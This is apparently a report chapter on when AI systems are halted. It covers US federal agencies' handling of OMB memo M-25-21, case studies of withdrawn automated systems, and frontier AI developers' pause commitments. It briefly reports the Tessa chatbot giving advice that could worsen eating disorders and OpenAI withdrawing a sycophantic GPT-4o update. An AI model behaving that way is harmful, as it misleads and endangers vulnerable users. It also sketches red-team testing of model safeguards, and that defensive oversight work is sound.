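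The new memo kept the duty to comply or stop, but the table shows that it became easier for an agency to avoid that duty, through pilots and through findings by less senior officials. The memo also gave agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline until April 2026 to document their safeguards.

### The seven minimum practices

M-25-21 requires an agency with a high-impact use to:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
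- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review
- monitor performance and look for harmful effects
- train and assess the people who operate the AI
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

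The impact assessment comes closest to NIST's determination of whether to proceed. It must state the AI's purpose, compare its expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and describe the potential impacts of both using and not using it. An official then signs to accept the risk, so the agency must at least be able to name the person who decided, which Manage 1.1 does not require. The signature requirement does not specify how much risk that person may accept.

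The duty is also only to stop using AI, whereas NIST's cease clause covers development as well. An agency whose tool fails its tests can keep developing it.

### One benefits tool and its possible ends

Suppose an agency pays disability benefits and uses an AI tool that reads each application and recommends approval or denial. Employees make the final decision. M-25-21 presumes that AI used in deciding requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact, so by default the agency must apply all seven practices. If it applies them by the deadline, it can keep using the tool.

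If nobody independent has reviewed the impact assessment by April 3, 2026, the agency must switch off the recommendations, even if the tool has made no known mistakes. The rule applies only to the AI functionality, so employees can keep using the software that stores the applications. The recommendations can return once the review is finished.

A worse case is a tool whose paperwork is complete but which keeps recommending denial for people with rare illnesses. If engineers cannot fix this, the agency may still be able to reduce the risk by letting the tool recommend only approvals and sending every other application to an employee. If no arrangement like this works, the agency must stop using the tool. But M-25-21 does not define "proper" mitigation, so an official who wants to keep the tool could decide that the remaining errors are tolerable.

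The agency also has several ways to keep the tool without completing every practice.

AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. An official could therefore find that the use is not high-impact because the employees, not the tool, supply the basis for each decision. Having a human in the process is not enough to support that finding, because the memo says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for the agency's use of AI, can reverse the finding at any time.

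If employees follow the tool's recommendation 97% of the time, they may be approving whatever it suggests, or the tool may usually be right. The agency could find out by giving them 50 old applications with deliberately wrong recommendations. If they follow 40 of those recommendations, it would be hard to argue that the tool is not a principal basis for their decisions.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more required practices for a specific system after finding in writing that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, if switching off a tool that lacks a required review would delay urgent payments to thousands of people, the officer might waive the review. The officer cannot delegate this power, must tell OMB about the waiver within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. The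 agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

The agency could run a pilot, confining the tool to one office for three months. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let applicants opt in and out where possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense, because an agency cannot learn how a tool works in practice without trying it. But OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, and losing benefits during one harms an applicant as much as losing them afterward.

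OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices but does not require them to. The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, as defined by statute. Neither exclusion would apply to the benefits agency. During the 2023 consultation, some commenters worried that agencies could cite a trivial security purpose to exempt law enforcement or immigration tools. OMB replied that it lacked the authority to cover national security systems and that the law limits which systems qualify.

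An applicant who thinks the agency has used one of these routes improperly cannot rely on M-25-21, because it creates no rights for the public. The applicant would have to find a law that the agency broke.

### Before the deadline

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found about 20 of them for its article *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). In those plans, most agencies described a process for granting waivers, but none said it had granted one.

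The next evidence came from agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Brookings think tank, counts more than 3,600 uses for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Where that information is missing, people outside the agency cannot tell whether it followed the required practice.

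FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired about 9% of the uses in the inventory, or roughly 325. This does not show that the rule caused the retirements, because agencies began publishing the entries in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline, and FedScoop gives no reasons for the retirements. Agencies also drop software because it costs too much, works badly or has a better replacement. The total also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

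### What happened on April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and got very uneven answers, which it reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did or said | What remained unclear or undone |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | It named none, and its new inventory lists one high-impact use |
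| NASA | Said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements | Its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | FedScoop does not identify the four |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | Its other two listed no appeal process |
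| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | It did not reply to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate any use | Its inventory gives no risk levels |

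The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted updated inventories. A funding lapse had partly shut down Homeland Security for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay. But the department was using Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them by comparing their faces with government records. The public can't check whether the safeguards for such a tool exist while the inventory is late.

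The entries for NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency are more troubling than the missing replies. Each agency listed a high-impact use with unfinished safeguards after M-25-21's deadline to finish them or stop using the AI. Unless a waiver or another exemption applied, on a plain reading they should have switched the AI off, but both described work on the safeguards as under way. An agency that treats the deadline as a target for completing paperwork is treating a requirement as a recommendation.

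Few agencies had a waiver in use. In the one example that FedScoop describes, the Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classified the tool as not high-impact and such tools need no waiver. The officials may just have been careful, but the entry suggests that some of them were unsure how the rule worked.

### Homeland Security's late inventory

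Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The inventory listed over 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and the department had now filled in most of the sections on safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found several changes that meant the rule no longer applied to some uses.

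Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

A pilot label on a tool that has already run for ten months is hard to accept without an explanation. The label would be right if the agency had cut the tool back to a small trial. If the agency changed only the label, it has used an exemption meant for experiments to keep an established system running.

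The department also raised one tool to high-impact, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine, and described its safeguards. But it marked the appeal process "not applicable", and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

Homeland Security had retired four uses since January, three of them high-impact:

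- Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond while a case was pending
- an ICE tool for screening résumés, first deployed in January 2026
- a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water

### Whether the rule stopped anything

The rule probably stopped a few uses, but no public source names one and attributes its end to the rule.

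The best evidence that agencies stopped AI uses because of this duty comes from Veterans Affairs, which took four high-impact uses out of operation around the deadline and so exempted them from the requirements. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a use that returns to pre-deployment may be back in service a few months later. The statements from Labor and NASA are weaker evidence. Labor's would be true even if every use had met the standards and it had nothing to discontinue.

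Homeland Security has not linked its retirement of Hurricane Score to M-25-21. Hurricane Score would be the most important example if the rule had ended it, because it rated individual people and had been running for seven years. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. If so, the department already had a good reason to retire the predictive tool before the deadline.

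An effective rule and an ignored one could both produce very few shutdowns. The rule's main effect may be on agencies that completed the safeguards so that they could keep their systems, as Veterans Affairs reported doing for 90 uses. Some agencies may also have dropped risky projects before they reached an inventory. To distinguish these effects from noncompliance, OMB could require agencies to give a reason for every retirement and downgrade.

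### Proper scoping or evasion

Reclassification matters more than waivers because it exempts a use from all seven practices at once, and agencies have used it far more. The 2025 inventory contained 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four that kept the high-impact label. FedScoop reported in January that Homeland Security used this category heavily.

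The case for reclassifying is that OMB wanted safeguards in proportion to risk, and an assistant that summarizes meetings does not need an appeal process. Energy's downgrade of Copilot is plausible because most people use the product for ordinary office work. It would be less plausible if staff at the laboratory used Copilot to decide who could enter a secure building. The classification should depend on how a product is used, and an outsider can learn little about that from its name.

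The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, thinks agencies have been too cautious with AI. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* reports that hiring takes 87 days on average. On August 27, 2026, OPM's director sent agencies guidance on when AI in hiring is high-impact. The guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), concludes that even résumé screening generally is not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it.

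Kupor says the agency must still treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output, whatever its written procedure says. An official whose recorded reasons only restate the AI's reasons has not made an independent decision. This reading of "principal basis" is sensible, and stricter than the view that a human signature always takes a system outside the rule.

The conditions conflict with the reason for using the AI, which is to save time. If 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application, reading them all takes 100 hours. Reading a two-minute AI summary of each takes about 13. Reviewing the record independently would take most of the 100 hours, so an official who finishes much sooner probably hasn't done it. The AI can shorten the review by pointing to the relevant page of each application, but it can also leave out the page that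 would have changed the official's mind.

Critics accept that some narrowing is necessary but think the test is wrong. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. Friedler would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. Her test would cover more of the tools that matter, but it would also cover a search engine that finds a file an official has asked for. As a middle course, agencies could ask whether a different output from the AI would often have led to a different decision, and measure this with planted errors, as in the example of the benefits tool.

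The dispute predates the Trump administration. M-24-10 also used the words "principal basis", and the law and policy site Just Security criticized Homeland Security for interpreting them narrowly. Both memos refer to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, but Brookings describes the test as whether AI is "the principal basis". An agency that applied that wording would exempt a tool that carried as much weight as the official's own judgment, which the memos do not allow.

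The figures do not show wholesale evasion. Brookings matched AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those previously labeled as affecting rights or safety, or 85%, were still labeled high-impact. Agencies downgraded 32 and gave the label to eight others for the first time. But the 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them a tool that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Even if an agent makes every decision about the threats at the top of the list, the tool in effect decides which ones nobody reads until later. M-25-21 warns that AI can create risk by silently declining to act.

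A reclassification is easiest to defend when the agency has changed how people use the tool or publishes specific reasons for thinking the original label was wrong. Homeland Security published such reasons for a visa database, explaining that officers use the AI as an advanced search function. The traveler identity tool had no such explanation. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each reclassification, where the law allows. Unless Customs and Border Protection published its reasons elsewhere or had a legal ground for withholding them, it violated this requirement when it reclassified the tool.

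### Newer policy and the order on Anthropic's products

M-25-21 was still the controlling policy in late August 2026, when Kupor told agencies to follow it wherever OPM's guidance differed from it. OMB issued a newer AI memo, M-26-04, in December 2025, but it covers agency purchasing. M-26-04 gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

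The administration's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's products from federal agencies is separate from this duty. It was directed at a supplier and did not come from a review of particular uses. If the benefits tool ran on Anthropic's model Claude, the order would apply even if the tool met all seven practices. Moving a noncompliant tool to another company's model would not make it compliant. The agency would still have to add the missing safeguards, and it would have to retest the tool because a new model may make different mistakes.

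## Systems that organizations have withdrawn or halted

US federal agencies retired roughly 325 AI uses in 2025, and the public knows little about why. The public knows more about systems whose withdrawal involved news stories, lawsuits or official reviews. Two studies have collected such cases and looked at what makes organizations stop and how long they take to do so.

### Two studies of cancelled systems

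*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that governments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. It defines these as technical systems designed to help or replace human decision-making, so the total includes simple data matching as well as machine learning. In 2020, the Data Justice Lab researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

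Governments stopped three of the systems during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Excluding those, 31 of 43 stops, or 72%, came after a system was in use.

| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
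| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

The cases average about 2.4 factors each, so the table does not show that poor performance alone ended half of the systems. An agency may start to doubt a system only after a newspaper criticizes it. The "legal action" row includes nine city councils that passed bans, which leaves at most ten lawsuits or formal complaints.

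*The Fall of an Algorithm* covers 40 campaigns against particular algorithms used by companies and governments. In 24 of them, at least one organization abandoned the algorithm. The other 16 algorithms were still in use, so abandoned algorithms can be compared with surviving ones, a comparison the first study lacks. The researchers built a timeline for each case from public sources and looked for differences between algorithms that were abandoned quickly and those that were abandoned slowly.

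In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to stop. Cases that depended on courts or regulators took much longer, often several years, and cost a lot. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. Systems that other processes depended on were harder to withdraw. When a court ruled against an Arkansas algorithm that allocated home care, officials had to rush to train human assessors. These patterns are plausible, but they come from 40 cases chosen partly because they were well documented, and nobody has measured the effects in a representative sample.

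Quiet cancellations are the biggest gap in both studies. Suppose organizations cancel 1,000 systems, 900 of them quietly because of cost or poor results and 100 after public criticism. If researchers find 60% of the criticized systems but only 2% of the others, their sample will contain 60 criticized systems and 18 others. Public criticism will seem to explain 77% of cancellations, when the true figure is 10%.

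The federal inventories suggest that this gap is large. One government reported retiring about five times as many AI uses in a year as Redden and colleagues found across several countries. The comparison is rough because the inventories include minor office tools that journalists would not cover.

In the six cases below, organizations withdrew or halted systems for different reasons. NIST published its framework in January 2023, after most of these decisions, and there is no sign that any of the organizations was following it. The framework provisions named here only describe what each organization did.

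### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted to automate the search for talented people, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

Amazon trained its recruiting models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Its team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each recognizing about 50,000 terms. NYSSCPA's *Amazon Discards Computer Program for Vetting Resumes* (2018) says the models gave weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and little weight to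 technical skills that many applicants shared.

Amazon's own specialists found the bias by 2015, and the company disbanded the team before Reuters reported on the project in October 2018. The tool also returned results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), so removing the bias would not have been enough to make it useful.

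Manage 1.1 describes this decision best, because it covers both whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The tool did not achieve its purpose, and its bias would have been a reason not to proceed even if it had.

A preset limit could probably have ended the project sooner, but only if the team had used the right test. Submitting each résumé twice with only the applicant's first name changed might have produced matching scores, because the models had learned from verbs. Comparing the scores of men and women whom recruiters considered equally good would have been more likely to reveal the problem. The team could have done this with its first few models, before building hundreds more.

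### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers based on an algorithm and the judgment of pricing analysts, then renovated and resold the homes. To make money, it had to predict each home's sale price three to six months ahead.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business because home prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back, and it forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, and that it would cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

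Zillow had set a limit in advance on the average profit or loss on a home, which was supposed to stay within 2% of breaking even. A letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, gives this as "guardrails" of plus or minus 200 basis points for the business's unit economics. The company expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter, about 12 percentage points below the second-quarter result. The second-quarter result must therefore have been a profit of around 6%, three times the limit.

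Zillow's first warning was an unexpectedly large profit, which came from prices rising faster than its model predicted. A forecast that badly underestimates prices can soon overestimate them just as badly, turning profits into losses. Zillow had sensibly set both an upper and a lower limit, but it kept buying homes after exceeding the upper one.

Zillow did not pause new purchases until October 18, three and a half months after the second quarter ended. The third-quarter write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in that quarter. If Zillow had stopped making offers when it saw the second-quarter results, it would have avoided much of that loss, although it would still have had to complete purchases already under contract. Stopping then would have been hard to explain to investors, since the business had just had a very good quarter.

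The algorithm may not have caused the whole loss. Investors sued, alleging that managers who wanted to catch up with competitors had added as much as 7% to the algorithm's offers. A 2024 court order, which Zillow Group (2026) attached to its appeal to the Supreme Court, summarizes the allegation. In the fall of 2021 Zillow reportedly planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, averaging $400,000 each. An extra 7% on a home at that price is $28,000, nearly as much as the average write-down. But 7% was the alleged maximum, so the extra payments probably explain only part of the loss.

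Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the investor lawsuit, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). No court will decide whether the allegation is true unless the settlement falls through.

Zillow's decision to close its home-buying business was also the kind described in Manage 1.1. Its chief executive said the company could not predict prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in", which is a judgment about both purpose and risk. Spreading the closure over several quarters fits Govern 1.7, which covers retiring systems safely. Zillow did not replace the business with anything similar and went back to its listings, advertising and mortgages.

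### SyRI and the Dutch courts

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies, such as city governments and the tax office, could ask the social affairs minister to link their records in SyRI, including data on people's work, housing, property and fines. SyRI then produced "risk reports" on people or companies that seemed worth investigating. The government did not separately notify the people in these reports, though they could ask whether they were in one.

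The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces the method to earlier projects. In 2005, officials used water consumption figures to check the living situations of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The Dutch data protection authority criticized this, and investigators responded by linking records in a separate environment they called the "black box". A 2014 law gave SyRI a legal basis, and the government launched five projects under it from 2015.

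Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the government in March 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. In February 2020, the court ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. It declared that the law had no binding effect.

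According to *The Fall of an Algorithm*, SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents. The Hague District Court's summary of its ruling includes no such finding. Under the court's reasoning, a more accurate SyRI could have been just as unlawful.

The closest match to a court order is one of the Playbook's triggers under Manage 2.4, for cases in which the feasible ways of reducing a risk do not satisfy the law, though none of the framework's main provisions on stopping fits such an order well. Before launch, the government could have set a yes-or-no condition, such as running only systems whose risk model an independent body could inspect. A numerical threshold would not have helped, because the fault was not an error rate.

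The ruling applied to the law "in its current form". The government could therefore have tried again with a more open system.

### Oregon's child-welfare screening tool

Oregon's Department of Human Services spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted the risk of child maltreatment, to help staff screen calls about possible abuse or neglect. In 2022 the Associated Press published a story on such tools, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the department about racial bias. The department decided to stop using the algorithm two weeks after the story appeared, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm*.

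The department made the decision itself, but the timing suggests that outside attention prompted it. Managers may already have had doubts, and the story could have made it easier to act on them. The department did not reopen the investigations it had closed while the tool was in use.

Manage 1.1 fits the final decision, but that decision came too late. A pilot is meant to determine whether a system should go ahead, and this one ran for four years without settling that. An end date would have been more useful than a performance threshold. If the department had agreed to end the pilot after 12 months unless someone senior signed a renewal, it would have had to look at the results at least three times before the story appeared.

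The department would have had to compare its staff's decisions with and without the algorithm to find out whether children were safer after it was stopped.

### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia used an automated system, which became known as "robodebt", to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The matching process was prone to errors, and the government expected the people it accused to prove they did not owe the money. Michigan had made a similar mistake from 2013 to 2015 with a system for detecting unemployment fraud.

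The two systems wrongly targeted thousands of people, and Redden and colleagues link them to wrongful debt collection, bankruptcy, family breakdown and illness. Both continued for years despite official reviews, critical news coverage and lawsuits. Robodebt ran for nearly four years before legal challenges helped end it.

These cases fit the cease clause better than the others here, since severe harms were actually occurring. They also support the criticism that the clause cannot force a determined organization to stop. The Australian government had enough evidence, but it had no rule, or person with enough authority, to turn that evidence into a halt.

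A preset threshold could have worked very well here, because officials can check a debt by hand. Suppose one debt in five was wrong, and the government had agreed to stop if a manual check of 100 debts found five or more errors. The chance of finding fewer than five, and so missing the threshold, would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The check would have taken a small team perhaps a week or two.

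Such a rule works only if the people doing the checking do not report to the manager whose savings target depends on the debts.

### The Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered a wellness chatbot called Tessa. Shortly after NEDA fired the staff of its telephone helpline, users found that Tessa was giving advice that could make an eating disorder worse. One user described such a conversation on Instagram. A NEDA vice president commented that she was lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. NEDA then withdrew the chatbot.

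Manage 2.4 best describes this case because NEDA deactivated Tessa, a running system whose outcomes were the opposite of what NEDA intended. But the provision also implies preparing for deactivation, and NEDA had just dismissed the helpline staff who could most easily have taken over, so someone who turned to the helpline and then to Tessa could have lost both.

As with other severe harms, one confirmed case of dangerous advice should be enough to switch the system off while staff investigate. Confirming the case quickly is harder. NEDA initially denied that the bot had given such advice, although staff could have read the conversation or asked the bot the same questions.

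Tessa was technically easy to remove because no other process depended on it, which is common with consumer chatbots. OpenAI also quickly withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 once the company accepted that there was a problem.

### How the cases compare

| System | What prompted the stop | How long it took | Closest provision | What might have stopped it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
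| Amazon's recruiting tool | The company's own specialists | Up to three years after they found the bias | Manage 1.1 | A limit on score differences between equally good men and women |
| Zillow Offers | Forecasting errors and losses | About three and a half months from the end of the second quarter to the pause | Manage 1.1 | Enforcing the limit it already had |
| SyRI | A lawsuit | 22 months from summons to ruling | Playbook trigger on laws, under Manage 2.4 | A condition that outsiders can inspect the system |
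| Oregon's screening tool | A news story and a senator's questions | Two weeks after the story, four years into the pilot | Manage 1.1 | An end date for the pilot |
| Robodebt | Legal challenges, after years of criticism | Nearly four years in use | Cease clause | Manual checks of a sample of debts |
| Tessa | Users' posts on social media | Not established | Manage 2.4 | Switching off after one confirmed case |

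Only the stops at Amazon and Zillow began inside the organization, and both involved systems that were failing their owners. Amazon was paying engineers to build a system that did not find good applicants, and Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. In the other four cases, most of the harm or intrusion affected people outside the organization, and most of the effort to end it also came from outside. One would expect this if organizations notice their own losses sooner than other people's. Robodebt is the clearest example, since a wrongly claimed debt looked like a saving in the government's accounts until someone successfully challenged it.

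Amazon stopped during an experiment, so it probably limited the harm to applicants. The other five systems were already affecting people, or in Zillow's case the company's own finances, when they were halted. Some stops come earlier. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an outside review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and the findings informed its decision not to adopt the system. In many places, the facial recognition bans in Redden and colleagues' sample also came before official use, although some police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers.

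Thresholds would have helped in only some of these cases. Zillow's experience suggests that the number matters less than what happens when someone exceeds it. If the company had programmed its purchasing system to stop making offers outside the limit, managers would have had to decide deliberately to restart it. Because the limit was just a figure in a business plan, it was easy to overlook in a profitable quarter. Knight Capital's position limit failed for much the same reason.

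### Temporary and permanent stops

A temporary stop can quickly become permanent if the organization looks closely and finds a worse problem than the one that prompted the stop. In October 2021, Zillow said it would pause home purchases until the end of the year because of a renovation backlog and a worker shortage. Fifteen days later it announced that it would close its home-buying business, mainly because prices were unpredictable.

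A halt can also have a fixed term. In 2023 the FTC banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after finding that it had used the technology without reasonable safeguards. Under NIST's cease clause, a halt should instead last until the organization can manage the risk. A fixed term is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, but it may end too soon or continue after the company has solved the problem.

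When a customer drops a system, the supplier can usually still sell it to others. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". It still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the algorithms.

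In the framework's terms, the Los Angeles police made a determination about their own use of PredPol, and each remaining city would have had to make its own. A city could reasonably decide differently if its data or needs differed, but it should at least know why Los Angeles stopped. Redden and colleagues recommend that any government planning a system publicly explain how it has dealt with the failures of earlier ones.

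### What six selected cases can show

The six cases are enough to disprove a few general claims. Organizations can stop systems in which they have invested a lot, as Zillow did even though it meant cutting a quarter of its workforce. Evidence of harm does not reliably lead to a halt, since robodebt continued long after such evidence appeared. Zillow's case also shows that setting a limit in advance is not sufficient.

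The cases cannot show how often organizations stop dangerous systems, or whether inside or outside pressure usually works better. They were selected to include different triggers, so the even spread across company staff, courts, journalists and users does not indicate how common each one is. The cases also do not show that preset thresholds would have worked as well as they seem to in hindsight, because it is easier to choose the right test for a recruiting tool after learning that it preferred certain verbs.

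The cases in which thresholds work best may also be the hardest to find. If a hospital's monitoring switches off a faulty alert within an hour and nobody is hurt, journalists are unlikely to hear about it, and neither study would include it. Redden and colleagues want governments to keep continually updated public registers of their automated systems. If those registers recorded the date of each halt, the reason for it and any limit that triggered it, researchers could start to compare the thresholds that worked with the ones that organizations ignored.

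## What frontier AI developers have promised about pausing

Zillow kept buying homes after exceeding a limit it had set for itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also set themselves limits, and several have promised to delay or stop work on a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards. Most of these promises are voluntary, and Anthropic has substantially rewritten its own.

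### How a pause commitment works

In a pause commitment, a developer specifies a dangerous capability, how to test for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and what the developer will do if those safeguards are missing.

A developer might worry that its model could help people with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. To test this, it could give 50 science graduates a planning exercise, let 25 of them use the model, and have experts grade the plans. If the model helps too much, the developer needs filters to block requests for help with such weapons and security to stop thieves from copying the weights. It might promise to withhold the model until hired attackers have tried for a month to get past the filters and failed.

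Each part leaves room for judgment. If nine graduates produce a workable plan with the model and five produce one without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, someone has to decide whether it is too large.

What a developer promises to stop matters just as much. A developer that promises only to withhold a release can keep training the model and using it internally. A promise about training is harder to keep because much of a model's ability may become apparent only late in training, so the developer has to test partly trained versions or forecast what the finished model will do.

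### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

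Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". The company would further develop and deploy its models only if it judged that the remaining risks would stay below those thresholds. According to a UK government press release, the companies committed, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds.

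This promise is close to NIST's cease clause and also covers development. It is firmer in that each company has to publish its thresholds. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The commitments don't specify how anyone outside the company could check, and no penalty applies to a company that breaks them.

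### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, eight months before the AI Seoul Summit. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

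The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave Anthropic more discretion over testing. The company would argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. The second version also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed several small lapses under the first version, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late.

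Some of this flexibility was reasonable, because a test written in 2023 might miss a danger nobody had thought of or flag an ability that turned out to be harmless. But the flexibility also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had met its own standard.

Under a 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, missing safeguards did not automatically require a halt either. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not put them in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels, so temporary protections could take the place of a pause.

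On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the level of risk. That may be correct, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it makes the standard less credible.

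### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

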